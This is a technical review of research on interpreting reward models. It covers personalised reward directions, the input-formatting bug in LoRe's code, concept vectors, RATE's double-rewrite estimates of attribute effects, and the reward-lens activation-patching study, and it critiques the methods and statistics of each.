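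Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to frozen hidden states from a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1 8B. They used PRISM, with 1,029 people, and Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 English-language users who each had at least 50 preference pairs (median 225).

On Community Alignment, the original reward model chose the preferred answer in 64.0% of held-out pairs, and RBD improved on this by 3.0 points. The whole gain came from the common direction. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the noise. The personal deviations also didn't help when the analysis included only users with at least 250 pairs, or when the penalty on deviations was weaker.

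Personal weights did not help new users either. For 60 people left out of training, the common direction predicted 66.6% of choices correctly. Adding a personal deviation fitted to 5 of a person's pairs lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 pairs gave 66.1%. On PRISM, a person's own direction also predicted their choices no better than another person's did, though PRISM has far less data per person.

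The improvement from the common direction may have little to do with the decomposition. In a separate fit on one split of Community Alignment, the common direction scored 70.5% and an ordinary logistic regression on the same pairs scored 64.9%. Both are single vectors applied to the same hidden states, so the logistic regression could in principle have found the common direction. The gap presumably comes from differences in how the two were fitted, such as the penalties.

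### Planted preferences

A null result could also mean that RBD can't detect personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data where they knew such preferences existed. They created 60 artificial users with different likes and dislikes over ten concepts, and had all of them judge the same pool of 1,200 answers. If each user had judged only answers written for them, one direction common to all users could have predicted their choices from signs of whom each answer was written for.

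On this data, a single direction for all users scored 52.2%, while users' own directions scored 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, users' own directions scored 40 points higher than other users' directions. The fitted directions were better at predicting choices than at identifying users, since about half of them were closer to another user's true direction than to that of the user they were fitted for.

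The results for the artificial users also show why it matters whether weights can be negative. With one shared direction, RBD scored 89.0% and LoRe 50.9%, because LoRe can't give opposite rewards to users with opposite tastes. With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%, because it could learn a direction and its negative.

In another control, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's real hidden states. They divided users into two groups, removed any existing preference along a chosen direction $r$, and made one group favour $r$ and the other $-r$. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it, so PRISM has enough pairs per person to show at least some personal preferences.

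The planted signal was very strong, however. The weakest version Eldagla and colleagues report was half as long as the median difference vector between a chosen and a rejected answer. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a difference vector's component along a random direction is typically only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or $1/64$, of its length, so even the weakest planted signal was about 32 times that size. They accept that the real data could still contain weaker personal preferences, or ones that a linear direction can't express.

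*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the personal part is small but may not be zero. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk with several language models without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 4.3 points higher than the original model, and a version that also adapted to their own past ratings 5.8 points higher than the original. The difference between the two trained models was significant in these ratings but not in participants' rankings. Kirk and colleagues trained the language models directly, without a reward model, so their result doesn't depend on RBD's assumptions.

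### The fault in LoRe's code

On Community Alignment, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the original reward model. It fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but only about 61% of held-out pairs, a sign that it had memorised the training data. These results look much worse than LoRe's published ones, and Eldagla and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the released code.

The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so every rejected answer reached the reward model with the brackets and quotation marks of a Python list. A model could identify the rejected answer from this punctuation alone, in both the training and test data. The score was about 98% with this fault and about 59% after the correction, roughly level with the original reward model.

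According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that a preprocessing bug had affected their published figures. The size of the effect is hard to determine because the published 71.0% on PRISM is far below 98%.

The fault also made all the directions converge on the one that detected list punctuation, so LoRe no longer had several dimensions to interpret. Someone naming that direction from its highest-scoring answers might have called it "clear writing" or "good formatting", and its high accuracy on held-out pairs would have seemed to confirm the name.

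### Concept vectors

To interpret RBD's common direction, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with concept vectors. For a concept such as confidence, a language model writes pairs of answers meant to differ only in how confident they are. The concept vector is the reward model's average hidden state for the more confident answers minus its average hidden state for the less confident ones. The cosine between this vector and the common direction measures their alignment, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

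The test compared eleven concepts with a common direction fitted to 941 Community Alignment users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts for the concepts. Seven concepts aligned with the common direction more closely than chance would explain, based on a comparison with 10,000 random directions.

| Concept | Cosine with common direction | Cosine with original reward head |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.252 |
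| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.494 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | −0.042 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.408 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.362 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.394 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.457 |

The cosines with the common direction are tiny. Even the confidence vector, which has the largest, accounts for only 0.6% of the common direction's squared length. These cosines still pass the test because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so any cosine above about 0.03 or below about -0.03 counts as significant. When Eldagla and colleagues removed the part of the common direction shared with the original reward head, repetition and factuality no longer passed.

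A concept can also matter to the reward even when its cosine is small, because cosines treat every direction in the hidden state equally, while answers vary much more along some directions than others. For example, suppose a hidden state has three independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The reward directions $(0.05, 1, 0)$ and $(0.05, 0, 1)$ have a cosine of about 0.002, but their rewards have a correlation of 0.96 because nearly all the variation comes from the first coordinate.

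Similarly, when Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD separately to two halves of the users, the two common directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. To compare a concept vector with a reward direction, it would therefore be more informative to correlate the scores they give to real answers than to measure the angle between them.

### The same concept from two language models

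A concept vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, including unintended differences. If a model's confident answers are also shorter, the "confidence" vector partly measures brevity. To see how much this matters, Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write texts for six concepts from identical prompts and compared the resulting vectors.

| Concept | Cosine between the two versions |
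|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |
| **Mean** | **0.667** |

A shortage of examples can't explain the disagreement, because vectors from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of at least 0.85 for every concept. This shows only that each model's writing is consistent, since a pattern found throughout its texts will appear in both halves.

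Repetition lowers the mean, and the other five concepts average 0.85. The two repetition vectors point in partly opposite directions, even though both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. The same reward could therefore seem to favour or penalise repetition, depending on which model wrote the examples.

Even the milder disagreements matter when the alignments are this small. The two confidence vectors are about 41 degrees apart, and a difference that large could easily remove or reverse a cosine of 0.077. With the second model's vectors, the concepts kept the same order of alignment with the common direction, but diversity's alignment was no longer significant. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the texts, or averaging vectors from several models.

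### How many concepts are there?

Separate names don't guarantee separate directions. One way to count the distinct directions in a set of vectors is its effective rank. Put the vectors in a matrix, whose singular values measure how far the set extends along each of several perpendicular axes. If $p_i$ is axis $i$'s share of the total, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

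Five perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 5, and five identical ones have an effective rank of 1. If one axis has 90% of the total and another has 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

The eleven concepts in the alignment test had an effective rank of 3.48. Five of them, all related to quality, had an effective rank of 1.54, so they spanned about one and a half independent directions. The vectors for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

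The seven significant alignments are therefore not independent, because a reward direction that aligns with one of several nearly parallel vectors will also align with the others, whichever attribute actually affects the reward. For example, the common direction's cosines with safety and values were 0.0297 and 0.0295. Neither was significant, but if one had been, the other almost certainly would have been too, and the test couldn't have shown which of the two attributes affected the reward.

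The overlap may come from the texts. A model asked for an unsafe answer may write one that is also unhelpful and inaccurate, which would make the three vectors similar. Or the reward model may have merged these qualities during preference training because they all predict which answer people prefer. It would help to compute the vectors from the same texts using the language model the reward model was built from. If the vectors were well separated in that model, preference training would be the likely cause, and better texts alone might not separate them in the reward model.

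## RATE: changing one attribute of a response and measuring the reward

The simplest way to test what a reward model rewards is to compare the average reward of answers that have an attribute with that of answers that lack it. Like a concept vector, this comparison reflects every other difference between the two groups.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, regardless of length. In the test data, 80% of the long answers are correct, but only 40% of the short ones. The long answers then average 1.6 points and the short ones 0.8, so length appears to add 0.8 points even though it has no effect on the reward. Collecting more answers of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

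Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, ask instead how the reward would change if the same answer became longer and stayed otherwise identical. In causal inference this is called an average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb E\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute. A dataset normally contains only one of them, so a language model has to write the other.

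### Rewriting twice

GPT-4o can make an answer longer on request, but it also tends to correct typos and tidy the formatting, even when told to change nothing else. The difference in reward between the original and the rewrite therefore reflects both length and tidiness. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to reverse the change in length, then compares the rewards of the two rewrites. Because both have been tidied, the effect of tidiness should cancel.

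Let $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ one that lacks it. The estimated effect for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the attribute} \\ R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has it} \end{cases}$$

and RATE averages $\delta$ over all answers.

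In one published example, the response explains why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good. ArmoRM gives the short original a reward of 0.1134, the longer rewrite 0.1267, and a second rewrite, which GPT-4o made short again, 0.1377. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length adds 0.0133. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives $0.1267 - 0.1377 = -0.0110$, so the estimated effect changes sign. The rewards of the two short versions differ by about 0.024, which is more than either estimate of the effect of length.

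Reber and colleagues also print eight randomly chosen answers from the same experiment, four long and four short. Their rewards give these averages:

| Method | Apparent effect of length |
|---|---|
| Long originals minus short originals | +0.0141 |
| Originals compared with one rewrite | +0.0188 |
| RATE | +0.0020 |

Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, and RATE's individual values range from −0.009 to +0.010. But the results show how much the choice of method can matter.

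RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must follow the same distribution in both directions, and they must add their own separate amount to the reward. Write the reward as $f(w,z) + e(\xi)$, where $w$ is the attribute, $z$ is whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and $\xi$ is whatever it may alter by accident. If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the accidental features of the two rewrites, the expected difference is

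$$f(1,z) + \mathbb E[e(\xi')] - f(0,z) - \mathbb E[e(\xi'')] = f(1,z) - f(0,z).$$

With a single rewrite, one of the two terms would be $e(\xi)$ for the original text, and nothing would cancel it. The resulting error has opposite signs for answers that start with the attribute and answers that start without it. It can therefore average out if both groups have equally many flaws to correct, and it distorts the estimate most when one group has more.

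Reber and colleagues offer the two assumptions to prove that the method can work, not to describe real rewriters. The second would fail if, for example, typos lowered the reward more in a formal answer than in a casual one.

### Tests where the answer is known

The RATE paper tests the method on an attribute that should have no effect on the reward, which is whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to the reviews that do. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening from "It was great" to "Great" and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It was", and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, neither of which has the typos, and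 finds no effect.

Across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero no matter how many typos the vowel reviews contained. The other two methods estimated a larger penalty for vowels as the number of typos grew.

A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length. As Reber and colleagues raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, the simple comparison of averages changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate fell slightly below zero, and RATE's estimate stayed the same. In a third test, on how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's reward, a single rewrite was nearly as stable as RATE, so the second rewrite isn't always worth paying for, though rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

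### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to ArmoRM, to the popular reward model FsfairX, and to OffsetBias, which NCSOFT trained to correct FsfairX's biases. Comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of how people measured it. OffsetBias also reduced FsfairX's length bias by less than comparing averages suggests, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

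The conclusion about length is narrow. GPT-4o was told to change only the length, so RATE measures something close to the effect of padding. Longer answers that contain more facts could still receive higher rewards. The effect of length can also be small on average but large on certain prompts, and reinforcement learning would exploit it on those prompts.

### Where rewriting fails

Some answers don't meaningfully have the attribute. For example, one answer was a question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes so that they were always the same size or perfectly square. The question had no sentiment, but after two rewrites it was about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and avoided datasets where they were common.

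A worse problem arises when one attribute can't change without another. One sample answer in the RATE paper says that potatoes, okra and some other vegetables are popular choices. To make it negative, GPT-4o called them unpopular. The reward fell from 0.109 to 0.090, then returned to 0.107 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. RATE counts the difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version is probably also false. Only the negative version has this error, so comparing the two rewrites doesn't cancel it.

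Rewriting can also destroy information. A good summary of treatments for anxiety had a reward of 0.164. When asked for an unhelpful version, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. GPT-4o couldn't recover the lost details from that sentence, so when asked for a helpful version, it asked the user for more information, and that response scored 0.040. RATE therefore estimates that helpfulness slightly lowers the reward for this answer. The error comes from the failed rewrite, not the reward model.

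Better instructions help with some of this. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model find the words that show the attribute, then edit only around them. Two AI judges scored these edits above 9 out of 10 on average, while plain requests to remove an attribute scored about 8. But a high score doesn't rule out side effects. In one example, an edit meant to make an answer more direct added "No—cattle cannot fly" before a muddled text that described cattle as having wings, and the reward rose by 2.7 points. The edit also made the answer more accurate, because the new sentence is correct and the old text barely was.

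Another safeguard is to check each edit and discard those that fail. In an example from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the edits to improve accuracy, completeness, clarity and format passed, but the edit for conciseness failed. Some attributes may be almost impossible to change without changing others. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) gives the relevance of a summary as an example.

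### A table of attribute changes against named scores

The same rewrites can test whether a reward model's named dimensions deserve their names. For each attribute $j$, one writes versions of many answers with and without it, and records every named score $a_k$:

$$M_{jk} = \text{average of } \big[a_k(\text{version with } j) - a_k(\text{version without } j)\big]$$

If the dimensions' names are accurate, the entries on the diagonal, where the scored attribute is the one that was changed, should be large and most of the others small. Nobody appears to have published such a table for a multi-attribute reward model. Reber and colleagues report only ArmoRM's final reward, but ArmoRM computes its nineteen scores to produce it, so their rewrites could fill in several rows with little extra computation. The closest result for a reward model is SMORM's on RM-Bench, which varies only correctness and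 style.

The following numbers are invented. They use NVIDIA's scale from 0 to 4.

| Change to the answer | Correctness score | Complexity score | Verbosity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a false claim with a true one | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Use more technical wording | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Add padding | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

Each score rises when its own attribute does, but the first column shows that the correctness score responds more to technical wording than to a corrected fact. Checking only the diagonal would miss this. With the weights of NVIDIA's 70B model, and no change in helpfulness or coherence, the correction raises the reward by $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. Technical wording raises it by $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.9 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.86$, and almost half of that comes from the correctness score. A model could learn this from correlated ratings, but the rewriter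 may also have made the claims more precise when it added technical wording, so somebody should check the facts in both versions before blaming the model.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on language models prompted to act as judges. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, they damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways, such as misspelling words, reordering sentences or contradicting the source. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, then scored the texts on separate criteria. Each kind of damage should have lowered only some of the scores, but the judges, including GPT-4, mixed up the criteria.

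Hu and colleagues expected some off-diagonal changes in their table. They arranged their criteria as a tree, so that a grammatical mistake should also lower the score for fluency, which includes grammar. In a reward model, correcting a fact should likewise raise helpfulness. *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) argues that having no off-target changes would even be suspicious, because one fault in a system has consequences elsewhere. In its tests of AI judges, each fault moved the other five scores by an average of 0.2 to 0.5 points. This argument is reasonable for a system whose parts depend on one another, but it could also be used to excuse any amount of confusion between scores. Specifying the expected pattern before the test, as Hu and colleagues did with their tree, avoids this problem.

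The table should probably have more rows than columns, because a test limited to the named attributes would miss leakage from attributes that have no score of their own. He et al. trained a language model to generate candidates for such attributes from pairs of answers. For one reward model, the candidates included repeating the user's details back to them and adding precise-looking confidence ranges.

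### Contrastive explanations

RATE estimates an average over many answers. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains single comparisons instead. GPT-4o edits the preferred answer to make it worse, and the rejected one to make it better, on each of 15 attributes. If an edit reverses the reward model's preference, the attribute counts as strongly relevant to that comparison. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing it reverses the preference.

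They compared two small reward models with the same architecture, only one of which had trained on data about harmlessness. On pairs from that dataset, the model trained on that data was especially sensitive to edits that made the preferred answer harmful. Oddly, in a conversation about betting on dog fights, its reward for a good refusal went up when GPT-4o made the refusal disrespectful to the user or added false information. Two larger models with 8 billion parameters each also preferred some disrespectful versions.

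Flip rates are hard to compare across attributes or datasets because they depend on how close the original comparison was. An edit that lowers an answer's reward by 1 point reverses a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 3. On HelpSteer2, Jiang and colleagues could reverse the preference from both sides in only a third of comparisons, compared with 80% on a dataset of short, helpful replies. *DynaCF* (2026) records how much the lead changes as well as whether the preference flips. Neither method has RATE's second rewrite, so side effects of the edit remain in their results.

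He et al. applied a stricter test to the attributes from Jiang et al. An attribute passed only if adding it to the worse answer raised that answer's reward and removing it from the better answer lowered that answer's reward. GPT-4o picked the three most promising attributes for each pair, and only 19% to 23% of them passed, depending on the reward model. More specific descriptions from the trained explainer passed 38% to 48% of the time. Broad names like "clarity" may therefore explain particular rewards poorly, even when they describe a real tendency.

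Jiang and colleagues looked only at the combined score of multi-attribute reward models. Scoring their edits on one named dimension could reveal individual answers where, for example, an insult raises the "helpfulness" score, but it couldn't show how common such answers are.

### Scoring every token

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which requires no rewriting. Each vocabulary had between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. Some models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, which few people would have thought to test.

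The search also showed that factors unrelated to the question affected rewards. With a prompt to name the worst thing ever, eight of the ten models gave higher rewards to more common words, even after Christian and colleagues accounted for how positive or negative the words were.

ArmoRM was one of the ten, but again only its final reward was tested. In a related test, it ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as the greatest of about 7,500 people, things and concepts. Running the search on each of its nineteen scores would show which of them rate the book highly and how the code-readability score treats words that aren't code. The search can't test attributes that need more than one word, such as coherence, verbosity and most kinds of correctness.

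Word lists make the results easier to measure. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used psychologists' lists of words for agency (such as "success") and communion (such as "friends"). Over 27 positively worded prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training. A score for a named attribute could also inherit such a preference, even if nothing in the ratings supported it.

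A list of words about honesty would still be a poor test of an "honesty" score, because an answer can contain the word "honesty" and be a lie.

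## reward-lens: tracing named dimensions inside two reward models

The *reward-lens* library, which Mohammed Suhail Nadaf released with a paper in April 2026, examines how the network inside a reward model arrives at a reward, whereas RATE and similar methods test the model from the outside. Nadaf applied it to two 8-billion-parameter models: a Skywork model that gives a single score, and ArmoRM, which weights nineteen named scores according to the prompt. If a model handles helpfulness and safety separately, different parts of the network should matter for each.

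### Three ways to trace a reward

Both models have 32 layers, and each layer has two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) then processes each token separately. Every block adds its output to a running total, so the final hidden state $h$ is a sum. If $e$ is the starting vector for the answer's last token, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the attention and MLP outputs in layer $\ell$, the reward (apart from a constant) is

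$$r = w \cdot h = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big).$$

Component attribution gives each block its own term in this sum. For a preference pair, a block's contribution is its term for the preferred answer minus its term for the rejected one. The formula omits the rescaling that both models apply to the hidden state just before the head.

The "reward lens" applies the head early, multiplying the running total after each layer by $w$ as if the remaining layers did not exist. This shows how the gap between two answers' scores develops across layers. Nadaf records the depth at which the gap first reaches half its final value.

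In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one block's output with its output for the rejected answer, and recomputes the later layers. If the reward falls, the block was necessary. The reverse swap, which puts the block's output for the preferred answer into the run on the rejected answer, tests whether the block is sufficient to restore the preferred answer's reward. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this distinction between necessity and sufficiency.

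### A large contribution that makes no difference

Contribution and causal effect can differ because later blocks respond to earlier ones. Suppose an early block C detects whether an answer is correct and writes $c = 1$ or $c = 0$ in a direction that the head ignores. Block A reads this signal and adds $a = 3c$ to the reward. Block B comes later and adds $3c - a$, which is whatever A has failed to supply. For a correct answer, the contributions are:

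| | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | C removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **0** |

Attribution assigns the whole reward to block A, even though removing A alone doesn't change the reward. It assigns none to block C, but removing C reduces the reward to zero. Removing one block at a time can also mislead, because removing either A or B alone has no effect, while removing both reduces the reward to zero.

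Language models contain similar arrangements. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a four-layer language model in which later blocks removed about 90% of one attention head's output. Attribution would still count the full output as the head's contribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition between components already exists in the undisturbed model, as it does in the formula for block B.

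### Where the preference appears

Nadaf used 200 RewardBench pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the average depth, as a fraction of the network, at which the gap reached half its final value, and the average size of the final gap.

| Quality | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
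| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

In Skywork, most of the preference appears in the last few layers. In ArmoRM it appears earlier on average, and the depth varies much more from pair to pair. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multi-objective design.

That explanation is doubtful. ArmoRM's developers kept its layers frozen while fitting the nineteen outputs, so the multi-objective training could not have changed where the network processes anything. It could only have changed the direction onto which the lens projects the hidden state. Running the lens on the original Bradley–Terry model, with that model's own head, would show how much this change matters.

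The depths may also partly reflect noise. Across all four qualities in ArmoRM, the smaller the final gap, the earlier the model reaches half of it. A random fluctuation in an early layer can easily reach half of a tiny gap. Correctness has the smallest gap, the earliest average depth and the largest spread between pairs.

The lens detects only information that already lies along $w$, and earlier layers may hold the same information in other directions. A late depth therefore also doesn't mean that the network computes its preference late. SARM computes an accurate reward from a middle layer, although its developers trained the layers below for that purpose.

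### Shared blocks and similar directions

To compare the qualities, Nadaf listed the ten blocks that contributed most to each one. Any two of Skywork's lists share nine or all ten blocks (a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 to 1.00), and any two of ArmoRM's share six to eight (0.43 to 0.67). Two random lists of ten from 64 blocks would typically share one or two. ArmoRM's lists vary more than Skywork's, but they still overlap far too much to show a separate mechanism for each quality.

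However, two objectives can share a component and use it for different purposes. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. They identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation for each objective. The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random neurons drawn in the same proportions from each layer.

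Silencing the shared neurons in models trained on both objectives lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Silencing the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, though each of those groups is only about half as large as the shared group. Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-objective models into the models trained on both. Activations from the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model usually changed accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but showed no clear pattern on helpfulness tasks. Qualities could therefore conflict even in a model with a high overlap like Skywork's.

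Nadaf also computed a direction for each quality by averaging the difference between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers in that quality's group of benchmark pairs. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. But the pairs are labeled only for which answer is better, and the directions, like concept vectors, include every average difference between the preferred and rejected answers. General quality could therefore make the cosines high even if the model represented safety and correctness separately. The cosines also don't show how similar ArmoRM's own safety and correctness outputs are.

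### Contribution compared with causal effect

The main result is about whether a block's contribution predicts the effect of patching it. Nadaf patched all 64 blocks for the first pair in each of three groups, then computed the rank correlation between the size of each block's contribution and the size of its causal effect.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
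| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| **Mean** | **−0.256** | **−0.027** |

Contribution did not predict causal effect in either model. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed most (5.60 for the final one), but patching them had almost no effect. The largest effects came from the MLPs in the first two layers, at 30.31 and 11.53. Nadaf attributes this to parallel paths that compensate for a missing late MLP but cannot replace an early one.

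Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP. In the example above, B could compensate for A because B came later, but only the final rescaling follows the last MLP, and it would cancel a large change only by coincidence. Replacing this MLP's output at the last token should therefore change the reward by roughly the MLP's contribution.

The paper's appendix suggests that the patch instead usually failed to copy the rejected answer's final activation to the preferred answer's last token. The two answers usually differ in length, and the library copies activations only at positions that exist in both. If the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's last token keeps its original activation. The patch then can't affect the reward, because the head reads only that token and no attention block follows the last MLP to carry information there from other tokens. If the rejected answer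 is longer, the last token receives an activation from partway through that answer rather than from its end.

The very large early effects are suspicious too. Patching one early MLP moved the reward by nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers, which is 6.4. The patched network combines the first MLP's output for one text with the word vectors of another, a mixture that never occurs in normal use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a model's input make the model behave abnormally, and warns that this can make conclusions unreliable. The library includes a check for abnormal activations, but Nadaf reports no results from it for these patches.

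Together, these problems could produce a negative correlation without any redundancy. Contributions are largest in the late layers, where the copying rule can suppress causal effects, while patching an early layer disturbs every later one. The general warning still holds because contribution and effect are different quantities, but patching three pairs per model in this way doesn't show how much they usually differ.

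Computing time is one reason for the small sample. Patching every block takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for component attribution, so covering all 600 pairs for these three qualities would take one GPU about 300 hours per model. A faster method called attribution patching, which is different from component attribution, estimates the effects of patching from gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of its error comes from the way later layers respond to a patch. Their correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1 8B, the language model on which Skywork is based. They suggest using the fast method to estimate every block's effect, then correcting only the estimates that a reliability score flags.

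### Concept slopes that repeat the cosines

Nadaf also added unit-length concept vectors to the hidden state and measured how much the reward changed per unit added. For Skywork, the reward rose linearly for every concept.

| Concept | Cosine with $w$ | Slope | Slope divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
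| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Nadaf takes the straight lines as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts as linear directions. But the last column is almost constant, and simple algebra explains why. By default, the library adds the vector $v$ at the final layer, where the head reads the hidden state. Adding $\alpha v$ there changes the reward by

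$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\,(w \cdot v) = \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert \cos(w, v).$$

Apart from the final rescaling, the slope is the cosine multiplied by the length of $w$. A random vector would also give a straight line, so the experiment adds no causal evidence to the cosines. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be a causal test, because the rest of the network would then process it.

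In the table, the confidence and hedging vectors raise the reward by similar amounts, even though the two attributes are near opposites. Both vectors may also reflect a difference in quality between the paired texts.

For ArmoRM, no concept had a cosine above 0.080 with the reward direction, and Nadaf concludes that the model's reward doesn't align clearly with any single concept. But these low cosines could come entirely from averaging, because the analysis used the plain average of ArmoRM's nineteen output directions as the reward direction. If those directions are perpendicular and equally long, each has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$ with their average. A concept with a cosine of 0.34 to one output direction (the same as agreement has with Skywork's reward) and zero to the rest would then have a cosine of about $0.34 \times 0.23 \approx 0.08$ with the average.

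The average also leaves out the gating network and the verbosity correction. It gives verbosity a weight of $+1/19$, or about 0.053, on every prompt, whereas ArmoRM's actual coefficient for verbosity was −0.109 on the earlier prompt about synonyms for "beautiful".

ArmoRM's slopes were about 1% of Skywork's, mostly because its rewards are on a smaller scale. One unit of the helpfulness vector changed ArmoRM's reward by 0.0079, which is about 10% of its average reward gap on helpfulness pairs, compared with 13% for Skywork.

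### Bias tests with two examples

The library tests each bias with one to three pairs of answers. In these tests, Skywork penalised confident wording and Markdown formatting, ArmoRM rewarded both, and both models strongly penalised flattery. Nadaf measured each bias with Cohen's $d$, the average difference in reward divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With two pairs, $d$ depends heavily on how close the two differences are. Differences of −1.0 and −1.2 give a $d$ of −7.8, while −0.2 and −2.0, which have the same average, give −0.9. Nadaf warns that the results are only indicative and recommends at least 30 pairs per bias.

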